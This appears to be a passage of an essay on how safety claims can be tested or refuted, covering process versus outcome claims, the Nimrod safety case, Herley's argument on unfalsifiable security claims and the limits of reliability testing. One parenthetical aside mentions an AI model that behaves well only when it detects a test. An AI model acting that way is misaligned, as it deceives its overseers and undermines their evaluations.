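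Insurers use a similar but more definite term, "probable maximum loss". The actuarial paper *Probable Maximum Loss* quotes one definition of it as the share of a property's value that is enough to pay for the loss from a given peril in a stated proportion of cases. If an insurer states 95 per cent of cases and 20 out of 100 fires cause losses above its figure, the figure was almost certainly too low. An insurer that covers many similar buildings may see enough fires to check its figure, but a reactor regulator can't expect to see enough meltdowns to do the same.

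### Which exclusions are defensible

Engineers can reasonably reply that no design can cope with every imaginable event. A pump that could survive a lorry driving over it would be too heavy to use at a bedside. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no analst can list every path to an accident, but thought it important to show with reasonable assurance that the omitted paths contribute little.

Concentrating on the worst imaginable case can also distract engineers from more likely ones. General Electric complained in the 1960s that the AEC's design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents, and WASH-1400 later confirmed this. In chemical engineering, *Use Maximum-Credible Accident Scenarios for Realistic and Reliable Risk Assessment* (CEP Magazine, 2001) similarly recommends analysing a range of possible incidents rather than only the worst.

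So reviewers can't object to exclusion as such, but they can ask whether the engineers fixed the excluded set in advance and gave a reason for each exclusion that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the engineers might exclude falls of more than two metres because hospitals reported none in ten million hours of use. A reviewer can then look for unreported falls or ask whether the wards in the data resemble the ones where the pump will be used. If the engineers said only that such falls are "not credible", the reviewer would have no stated evidence to check.

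When an excluded accident happens, engineers can reasonably add it to the list of credible accidents for future designs, provided they also treat it as evidence that their old estimate of its probability was too low. If they say only that the accident was not credible, they protect that estimate from evidence against it.

Engineers can also limit the harm in case an exclusion is wrong. The AEC's advisers wrote in 1960 that the number of deaths should not be "catastrophic" even in the most serious accident possible, one "not normally considered credible". When the AEC proposed this as an objective, Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected that designers couldn't work to it without knowing which accident it meant or how many deaths counted as catastrophic. The advisers had a more definite test for their own reviews. If the containment failed completely in their generalized accident, nobody in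 a nearby city should receive more than 200 rem. The AEC dropped the sentence about catastrophe from its final rule but required a minimum distance between reactors and large towns, partly because it accepted that accidents worse than those it planned for were conceivable.

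## Claims about design intent and process compliance

A manufacturer can avoid arguing about which accidents are credible by instead describing what it meant the system to do or the work that went into building it. These claims are often precise, true and easy to check, but they can stay true however many people the system hurts.

### Three claims about one shuttle bus

Suppose a company runs driverless shuttle buses through a town centre, and its safety case contains three claims:

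- The shuttle is designed to stop for pedestrians.
- The company developed the shuttle's software to standard X.
- The shuttle stops for pedestrians in at least 9,990 of every 10,000 encounters.

"Designed to stop for pedestrians" is a design-intent claim, because it describes what the designers meant the shuttle to do. An investigator could refute it from the design records, for instance by finding that no requirement mentions pedestrians. If the shuttle kills someone, the claim can still be true, because a sensor may have failed or a programmer may have made a mistake. The death only gives the investigator a reason to open the records. Readers can easily miss this, because "designed to stop", like "should not", sounds like a prediction. (Claims about an AI model's goals are harder still to check, since no designer wrote the goals down.)

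The claim about standard X is a process claim. A missing test report or a review signed by someone who never read the code would refute it. A death would not refute it, because a company can do everything a standard requires and still build a shuttle that hits people. Some process claims are also less definite than they look. The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, lets developers use alternative methods if the certifiers agree. Whether a company complied can then depend on what an official was willing to accept.

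"At least 9,990 of every 10,000" is an outcome claim. Once the company has defined an encounter and what counts as stopping, an eleventh failure in any batch of 10,000 would refute it. A single death refutes none of the three claims, but it does count as one of the ten failures the outcome claim allows. Near misses count too, so the company might find out that the claim is false before anyone dies. A badly wrong outcome claim can be refuted soon after a system enters service, as Boeing's estimate for the 787's battery was.

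### The bridging premise

Companies often use a process claim to support an outcome claim. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Standard X prescribes certain work for software this critical.
2. The company did that work on the shuttle.
3. Systems built this way are safe enough.

It follows that the shuttle is safe enough. Anyone can check the first premise by reading the standard, and an auditor can check the second. The audit is worth doing. In the 2014 exchange on the System Safety list, Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, complained that most people who call their work compliant have never read the standard.

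The third is the bridging premise, which connects the company's work to what happens on the street. Safety cases often leave it unstated. If shuttles start killing people and the audit finds nothing wrong, the deaths count against the bridging premise. A defender can protect it by insisting after every accident that someone must have failed to follow the rules, much as some people defended nuclear risk assessment after Fukushima.

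Engineers came to rely on process because they couldn't test software thoroughly. The slides for *Does SIL Live up to Expectations* (2019), a talk on railway signalling, show a small program with about 12 million paths through it. They compare relying on process to welding, where nobody can test every weld, so people rely on the welding process and the welder's competence.

The comparison is incomplete because an inspector can cut up sample welds and measure how many break, which is direct evidence that the process works. The experts who drafted IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, had little or no such evidence for software. They sorted the known techniques into four groups by how well they expected each to perform, and according to the slides, they must have relied on engineering judgement. These groups became the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs),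 of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

Railway standards pair SIL 4 with a rate of between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. But they treat design and software errors as impossible to quantify, and exclude them when checking whether a system meets the rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar warning from DO-178C that engineers can't use rates based on software levels "in the same way as hardware failure rates". So the standards don't assert the bridging premise as a number, and it is buyers who supply it when they see the level and the rate in the same table.

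### How good the evidence is

Buyers could still be right, and Short (2019) tried to find out in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* by adding up the operating hours of railway equipment said to meet SIL 4. Train control units on European trains had run for about 300 million hours. Four makes of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path, had run for about 410 million. He knew of no accident caused by a dangerous failure in any of this equipment.

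Short then assumed one accident, to be cautious, and got a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. This isn't very cautious, because even if accidents happened at that rate, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 710 million hours. With 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only rates above 4.2 per billion hours, about three times Short's figure. That is still within the SIL 4 range, and the true record is probably better, because Short had to leave out much equipment for lack of data.

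However, the SIL 4 range applies to dangerous failures, and most of those don't cause accidents. If a signal wrongly shows green when no train is near, probably nobody notices. Short found almost no published data on such failures in electronic equipment, though he knew of two or three from first-hand accounts. If one dangerous failure in ten led to an accident, 1.4 accidents per billion hours would mean 14 dangerous failures per billion hours, which is above the range. Railway companies keep records that could settle this, but Short doesn't expect the companies to publish them.

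Aviation has a good record too. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, although some had come from faulty requirements. DO-178C is about whether software does what its requirements state, so errors in the requirements are outside its scope. A later example of such an error is MCAS on the 737 MAX, which acted on a single sensor's reading because Boeing had specified that it should. The aviation record is therefore much better evidence that software built this way does what its requirements state than that systems built this way are safe enough.

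Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that software standards work overall, and they don't accept the good safety record as proof. The developers' care might explain both the compliance and the safety. Several people at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would go on building safe systems without the standards. A regulator might not mind what caused the record as long as it continued, but a shuttle company following the standard for the first time may do the required work without the care or experience that made earlier systems safe. The shuttle's software may also be more complex or autonomous than anything in the record.

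Graydon and Holloway note that standards rarely state their aims as testable hypotheses, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for a standard to work. For example, ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in cars, offers "guidance to help avoid" certain risks, and no number of crashes would show that the guidance had failed to help.

Safety engineers still disagree about this. In a February 2025 thread on the System Safety list, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, one engineer cited the operating histories of airborne equipment built to DO-178C as evidence of very high reliability. Another replied that one has to distinguish between the claims made and the evidence presented.

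### Process evidence and product evidence

Some engineers want certification to depend on evidence about the finished product instead. For the shuttle, process evidence might be a record that two engineers reviewed the braking code, while product evidence might be an analysis showing that the code commands full braking within a fifth of a second of detecting a person. The analysis could be wrong, but a critic can check it against the code or the shuttle. McDermid, in *Software Safety*, asks whether any evidence shows that risk varies with the level of rigour a standard requires, and discusses the advantages of using product evidence instead.

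The other side answers that companies are bad at judging their own products. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias. A contributor to *NYTimes*, another thread on the System Safety list, preferred prescriptive rules based on historical precedent, partly because reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the arguments. Rushby accepts that such rules work for building codes, but thinks they are weak because they rely on precedent and do nothing to anticipate new ways of going wrong.

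Most projects use both kinds of evidence, and the disagreement is about what to do when product evidence is insufficient. Martyn Thomas, who started the 2014 exchange, wrote that the usual answer is to "rely on having followed best practice, as described in Standard XYZ". He found this understandable, but thought professional integrity required engineers to show the customer or regulator the whole chain of reasoning, including the gap, and ask them to acknowledge that it was good enough. The customer would then have to decide consciously whether to accept the bridging premise.

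Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the premise by treating compliance with a standard as grounds for some degree of confidence that the software has no faults. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the chance that the software never fails is at least 90 per cent, however badly it would behave if it did contain a fault. One program can't confirm or refute this, but if 40 out of 100 programs built to the standard later failed, the 90 per cent figure would be very hard to defend.

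### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave thought that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

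According to the Review, most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounded. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the aircraft had flown in the form that later burned for little more than a third of that time. The RAF had also lost other Nimrods during those 30 years, including one whose crew ditched it in the sea because of a fire they couldn't put out.

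If everyone already assumes that an aircraft is safe, a safety case can only confirm that assumption. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how work on the safety case became what the Review called an "archaeological" exercise, in which people located old design documents to prove the aircraft was safe instead of analysing it afresh to look for gaps.

The individual claims in the safety case were easy to falsify, and several were false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of them. The safety case stated that the part of the aircraft where the fire later started had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. It stated that the hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million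 flying hours. By 2006, the fleet had a leak about once a fortnight. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, the RAF would have needed about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously to produce that many leaks.

A mechanic could have refuted the claim about fire protection by looking at the aircraft. But the air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, didn't know the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

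BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and didn't tell its customer how many it had left that way. The project team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody considered what this meant for the safety case.

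Observations could have contradicted the Nimrod safety case, but people had stopped treating them as relevant because what mattered to them was completing the document. Regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case since September 2002. In effect, the claim "the Nimrod is safe" had become "we have produced a safety case", a claim about process that a burst duct couldn't refute.

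In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" in the military, with audits that looked only at process. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, had warned in 2008 about claims such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that only refer the reader to a log of hazards. So requiring an argument about the product doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, advises its inspectors that people should assume a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe.

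### What process and intent claims are good for

An auditor can check process claims before anyone gets on the shuttle. Testing a single machine for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, this is partly why software requirements mostly concern how people develop the software, even though everyone cares about the product. A regulator who refused all process evidence would have to reject most new safety-critical software or approve it on even less evidence.

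Process claims can also support a direct test of the product. Suppose the company watches 10,000 encounters between shuttles and pedestrians, and the shuttles stop in 9,995 of them. The company can infer little from this about next month's shuttles if it can't tell which version of the software they will be running. "Every shuttle runs the version we tested" is both a process claim and an auxiliary assumption of the test. In this role it needs no bridging premise about how safe a whole class of systems is.

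A false process claim can also be enough to reject a safety case. If the company never tested the brakes in the rain, nobody should believe its outcome claim for wet streets, even if no shuttle has hit anyone yet. Checking compliance is therefore often more useful for showing that a safety case is inadequate than for showing that a system is safe.

Design intent can become testable as well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA worked with industry on the "Overarching Properties", a possible alternative to showing compliance with standards such as DO-178C. An applicant would have to show that its system has three properties:

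- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The intent property requires the shuttle's defined behavior to match what the town wants, not just what the designers had in mind. Suppose the designers defined a pedestrian as an upright figure moving on two legs. The shuttle would still be "designed to stop for pedestrians" in the ordinary sense, but it would lack the intent property because the town also wants it to stop for people in wheelchairs. A reviewer could find this gap by reading the definition. If nobody did and the shuttle hit a wheelchair user, the accident would be evidence against the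 claim of intent. An accident in which the shuttle ignored its own definition would instead be evidence against the claim of correctness.

Applying the three properties still requires judgement. Engineers could argue about what is "foreseeable", as they have about what is "credible", and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. An applicant could also turn the properties into headings for another set of documents, as happened to the Nimrod's safety case. But each property concerns the system or its specification, so a critic who examines those can find that the claim is false.

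A process or design-intent claim supports an outcome claim only if the outcome claim is still in the safety case. The company would have to state how often it expects the shuttle to fail, name the earlier systems behind that estimate, explain why the shuttle resembles them, and keep counting failures once the shuttle is on the road. If the failures exceeded the stated rate, the company would have to give up the outcome claim and reconsider the bridging premise, even if every audit had gone well.

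When a company's only response to an accident is "We followed the standard," it has replaced a claim about outcomes with a claim about process. That response is a reasonable answer to whether the company was negligent, which a court may well want to know. But a town deciding whether to let the company's shuttles run again tomorrow needs to know how often they fail to stop.

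## Claims that a safeguard is necessary, or that a system is unsafe

Suppose a town councillor says that the shuttles can't be safe without a human attendant, or simply that they are dangerous. Either claim may be harder to refute than anything in the company's safety case, even though it sounds more careful. Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, taking most of his examples from passwords.

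### Herley's proof

A condition is sufficient for safety if everything that meets it is safe. It is necessary if nothing can be safe without it. An attendant might be sufficient to make a shuttle safe but not necessary, if an automatic brake would also make it safe.

Herley defines Y as the set of all things that will avoid bad outcomes. For passwords, Y contains those that no attacker will ever guess. The definition has no time limit, and he assumes only that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens.

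If an attacker guesses a password, we know that it isn't in Y. If nobody has guessed it so far, we still don't know that it is in Y, because somebody might guess it tomorrow. Observation can therefore show that something is outside Y, but never that it is inside. This affects the two kinds of claim differently:

- **"X is sufficient"** means that everything with X is in Y. To refute it, a critic needs something that has X and is outside Y. One guessed 12-character password refutes the claim that 12 characters are enough.
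- **"X is necessary"** means that everything in Y has X. To refute it, a critic needs something that is in Y and lacks X. Since nobody can observe that anything is in Y, nobody can produce one.

An expert who has found a sufficient safeguard can go on to call it necessary, and no observation will contradict her. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because an attack could still happen.

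Deduction alone can't establish that a safeguard is necessary. A valid proof only draws out what its premises already contain, so a proof of necessity has to start from a premise that makes something necessary. "An attacker will try every six-letter password" is such a premise, and no period without attacks, however long, can refute it.

### Other definitions of security

Herley considers whether defining security differently would avoid the problem. A company could list goals and call a system secure if it meets them all. Anyone can observe whether a system meets the goals, so claims about what is necessary for meeting them are refutable. But the company cares about the goals only because it wants to avoid harm. If an attacker breaks into a system that meets every goal, the goals weren't sufficient and the company adds another. To show that one of the goals was unnecessary for avoiding harm,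 the company would again need a system it knew to be in Y.

The company could instead call a system secure only if harm cannot happen, and try to prove mathematically that it can't. Such proofs rest on assumptions about attackers. A proof that a defence is sufficient assumes there is something attackers can't do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem, and if that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. A proof that a defence is necessary assumes there is something attackers can do, such as get hold of the file of stored passwords, and if in fact they can't, nothing will reveal the mistake.

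Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives an example of a proof that turned out to be insufficient. The operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 researchers proved that it kept confidential information confidential. The proof hadn't covered timing, which the Spectre attack exploited four years later by inferring secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to run code.

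A more modest claim is that X improves security. We can test this by comparing people who use X with people who don't. If the users of X suffer more harm, the claim is false. But if the two groups fare about the same, a defender of X has several reasonable replies. X may help only in an event that didn't happen during the study, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the weakness X protects against because they found an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, a year-long study would need about 45 million users with X and 45 million without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that X halved the rate.

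Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report that companies with strict rules about the characters in passwords appear to fare no better than companies without them. A defender of the rules could answer that the strict companies faced more determined attackers.

A defender can also make the claim true by definition. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) discusses the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is a tautology, and it stays true even when an attacker has stolen the key and its length makes no difference.

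### Stating when the safeguard should help

Herley proposes fixing such claims by stating when the safeguard should make an observable difference. For lifeboats, the claim becomes "When a ship sinks, more people survive if it carries lifeboats." This would be false if survival rates were the same with and without them. The condition has to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is not, because someone defending the claim can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

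Many organisations used to make people change their passwords every few months, mainly to shut out anyone who had captured the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether the rule achieved this. They took the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at their university and measured how often someone who knew an old password could work out a later one. People tended to make small changes, such as "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". With unlimited guesses, the researchers' program broke 41 per cent of accounts, with an expected effort of under three seconds each. With online guessing, where systems allow only a few attempts, it broke 17 per cent.

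Changing a password often fails to shut the attacker out. It may still help in the other accounts, but whether it is worth the trouble depends partly on how often attackers hold an old password and want to keep using it. The repair always leaves a second question about how often the danger arises. We can test what lifeboats do when a ship sinks, but we also need to know how often ships sink. Saying "Sooner or later this ship will sink" is no easier to refute than the original claim.

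### Argued in but never out

Herley stresses that, as a result, people can justify adding a safeguard but never removing one. When a new attack shows that the existing safeguards aren't sufficient, people add another. No observation shows that an old one is unnecessary, so they keep it, and the list grows. In the lecture slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley asks which measures an ordinary person could skip even though Edward Snowden needs them. If the only argument for each measure is that it is necessary, there is no way to tell.

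A long enough list of safeguards can become impossible to follow. Suppose a woman has 100 accounts and has read that she should make every password random, never use one twice and never write one down. If each password has 40 bits of randomness, which makes it as hard to guess as 40 coin tosses, she has to memorise 4,000 bits. She also has to remember which password belongs to which account, which takes about 525 more bits because there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 ways to match them. Memorising all 4,525 or so bits is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. The calculation comes from *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*, by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot. Using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others, but that doesn't make it necessary.

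She could avoid this problem by using a password manager, which remembers her passwords for her. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires services to allow password managers. It also forbids services from requiring a mix of character types, or from making people change their passwords periodically without evidence of a compromise. An earlier NIST standard helped spread the rule about character types.

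People can evidently get safeguards dropped by argument. Researchers tested whether the password rules did what their supporters expected. Nobody found an account that will be secure forever without the rules, so this doesn't contradict Herley's proof. It took a long time, though. Herley and van Oorschot trace the advice on character types to 1978 and find few attempts to check it over the next three decades. Another recommendation from 1978, to store passwords only in scrambled form, had made it hard to see which passwords people chose.

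Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object that Herley and van Oorschot rely on an outdated philosophy of science. They argue that biologists and sociologists mostly gather evidence about mechanisms, meaning how the parts of something work together to produce an effect, rather than refute universal laws. The history of the password rules partly supports this view, since much of the evidence was about how people choose passwords. But that evidence counted against the rules only because the studies could have had the opposite result. If people had replaced their old passwords with unrelated ones, Zhang and colleagues' program would have failed.

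### Adding a time limit

Herley's proof works only for claims about an unlimited future. The claim that someone will guess any six-letter password within 15 years is refutable, and his own password refutes it. He accepts that naming an interval makes such a claim testable, but says that removing all reference to the future would seem to defeat the purpose of talking about security. I agree, but a claim about the next ten years still refers to the future, and it may cover everything a buyer cares about.

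Safety engineers also work with things that wear out. Once a hospital scraps an infusion pump, we can tell whether it avoided harm for its whole life. If it did so with only one valve, it is a counterexample to the claim that a pump needs two valves to avoid harm.

This refutation is too easy, because most pumps with one valve never hurt anyone and most ships without lifeboats reach port. People who call lifeboats necessary know this. They mean that the risk without lifeboats is too high, so they need to specify a rate of harm as well as a time limit.

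### Accidents and attackers

A claim that a safeguard is necessary can be tested much like other claims about frequency if it specifies a rate. Suppose an engineer says that pumps need a second valve to keep free flow below one case per million hours. Hospitals then run single-valve pumps for ten million hours and record no cases. If the true rate were one per million hours or higher, the chance of seeing no cases would be at most about one in 22,000. The engineer should probably give up the claim, provided the hospitals would have noticed free flow and the pumps faced ordinary use.

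She can also test the second valve by disabling the main one. If the second valve doesn't stop the flow, it doesn't work as a backup. If it does, she still needs to know how often main valves fail.

Attackers make past rates less reliable. Ten million hours without an attack may mean only that criminals had easier targets, and they could switch targets next week. Herley and van Oorschot dispute the common view that security is unique because attackers adapt, whereas storms don't change when engineers build better bridges. They point out that biologists study pathogens that evolve. Attackers also have limited time, money and knowledge, which is why Herley thinks probabilities remain useful in security.

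The contrast with accidents is one of degree, because new software can make a shuttle's past record a poor guide even though no pedestrian is trying to defeat the shuttle. In both fields, anyone who uses an old rate has to explain why conditions are still similar enough for it to apply.

### Warnings that a system is dangerous

If "the shuttle is dangerous" means that it will hurt someone eventually, no number of quiet years would refute it. Herley described the same problem in an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017): "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." A critic who gives no date therefore takes less risk of being shown wrong than a company that promises nobody will be hurt. (A warning that an AI model behaves well only when it detects a test can be just as hard to refute.)

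Some irrefutable warnings have good evidence behind them. Böhme argues that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. No program could refute this, because one with no known flaws may have undiscovered ones, and one with no flaws at all may not count as sufficiently large. Yet in 2024 a single contestant, Manfred Paul, successfully attacked Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at one hacking contest. Developers would be foolish to ignore Böhme's warning just because it is unfalsifiable.

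He recommends that the developers look for a flaw, repair both the program and the method that missed it, and then look for the next one. This makes the work testable at each step, because every new flaw refutes a claim that the existing defences were sufficient. But the developers could not learn from this procedure that they could drop a defence, so Herley's problem remains.

A critic can make a warning testable by making it more specific. "The shuttle will injure someone within two years" could turn out to be false. "The shuttle doesn't detect wheelchairs after dark" is better still, because an engineer could test it the same evening, before anyone is hurt.

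Safety regulators, such as Britain's nuclear inspectors, often start by presuming danger. This presumption doesn't need to be falsifiable, because it is a rule about who has to supply the evidence. There is good reason for it if wrongly approving a plant would be much worse than wrongly delaying one. But the regulator has to say what evidence would be enough. Otherwise the operator can never meet the burden of proof, and the presumption works like a warning that nobody can refute.

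## Claims that a failure is extremely rare

Aircraft regulators ask for numerical evidence, among other kinds. US rules require any failure that would prevent an airplane from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains that the FAA takes this to mean that such a failure is not expected during the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. Engineers may use a rate of about one per billion flight hours to help judge whether a design complies.

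A claimed rate of one failure per billion hours is far more definite than "acceptably safe". A few early failures can show that the claim is wrong, but confirming it takes more testing than anyone can do.

### Treating improbable outcomes as forbidden

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pump suffers free flow at most once in a billion hours, and two pumps fail on the first morning. These failures don't strictly contradict the claim, just as a long run of failures wouldn't strictly contradict the claim that the pump's safety valve fails 1 per cent of the time. Popper recognised this as a serious problem for his theory, because physicists relied on probability statements everywhere and he conceded that such statements were "impervious to strict falsification".

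Popper's answer was a rule of method, like the limit of 20 failures for the valve. Scientists decide beforehand to treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if the theory ruled them out, and they reject the theory if one occurs. Popper didn't want to fix a particular probability as the cut-off.

A cut-off alone isn't enough, because every result is improbable when described in enough detail. If the claim about the valve is true, the expected number of failures in 1,000 trials is ten. But the chance that the valve fails on any particular set of ten trials and no others is less than one in a million billion billion. If engineers rejected the claim after any improbable result, they would reject it whatever happened.

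The philosopher Donald Gillies developed Popper's idea into an explicit rule in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971). Under this rule, engineers choose a group of outcomes that would together be highly improbable if the claim were true, and give up the claim if the result falls in that group. For the valve, the group was "more than 20 failures".

The statistician Jerzy Neyman had objected to an earlier rule of this kind because it lets people choose different groups of results and reach opposite verdicts. "Fewer than three failures" is also highly improbable if the valve's true failure rate is 1 per cent. Two failures would therefore refute the claim for an engineer who chose that group, but not for a colleague who chose "more than 20". Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing the group that is most probable if the claim is false. Gillies replied that this requires restricting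 the alternatives artificially. His reply is weaker for safety claims, because the alternative people worry about is a higher failure rate. The group should therefore contain the results with too many failures.

*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) argues that people can disagree about the rule for rejecting a claim and still agree on which claims are falsifiable. Suppose someone sets a limit on the chance of rejecting a claim that is true. The claim is falsifiable if, however low the limit, some test stays within it and, if the claim is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as data accumulate. "At most one failure in a billion hours" meets this definition. But the definition doesn't limit how much data the test may need, so a claim can be falsifiable even if testing it would take a million years, far longer than a regulator can wait.

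### The rule of three

How much failure-free running would support such a claim? Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. If *r* is small, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is about e^(−*rn*). The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent, set

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

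Under the statistical rule of three, an engineer who observes *n* hours without a failure can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* per hour with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a higher rate would have produced no failures in that period less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Claimed rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one machine | Time with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
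| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the engineer has to replace the 3 with about 4.7. The rule also assumes that the machines run as they would in service and that someone notices every failure.

Refuting a bad claim can take much less time. If a machine that supposedly fails once in a billion hours really fails once in 10,000, a 10,000-hour test will probably produce a failure. If the claim were true, the chance of a failure in that time would be only one in 100,000.

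### What testing cannot show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a faster alternative to prolonged testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

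Some engineers hoped to extrapolate from how software improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

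Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately, run all three versions, and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. But suppose the teams make similar mistakes, so that two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 300.

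Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that versions fail independently. They found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli wrote of this kind of experiment that "negative results are possible, but never positive results." It can expose dependence where failures are fairly common, but it can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter for an airliner.

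They found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes only about 16 months. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't help aircraft makers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit using Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who initially knows nothing about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for some time without failing, should give it even odds of running that long again. That person would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to give the system even odds of lasting another billion.

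Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten systems, all of which met their targets. Starting from the same ignorance, we should give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of failure. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system rather than to the system in its real surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it fell far short of what was needed.

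They didn't conclude that the target was meaningless. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is reasonable, even though nobody can demonstrate in advance that a system meets it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the program that marked the answers right or wrong. Running the test for longer doesn't check these auxiliary assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit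 depends on the system and the budget. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

A reactor's emergency shutdown system is easier to test because it acts only on demand. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure. But requirements have become stricter. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, and the one for a later proposed reactor no more than once in a billion.

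### The Boeing 787 battery

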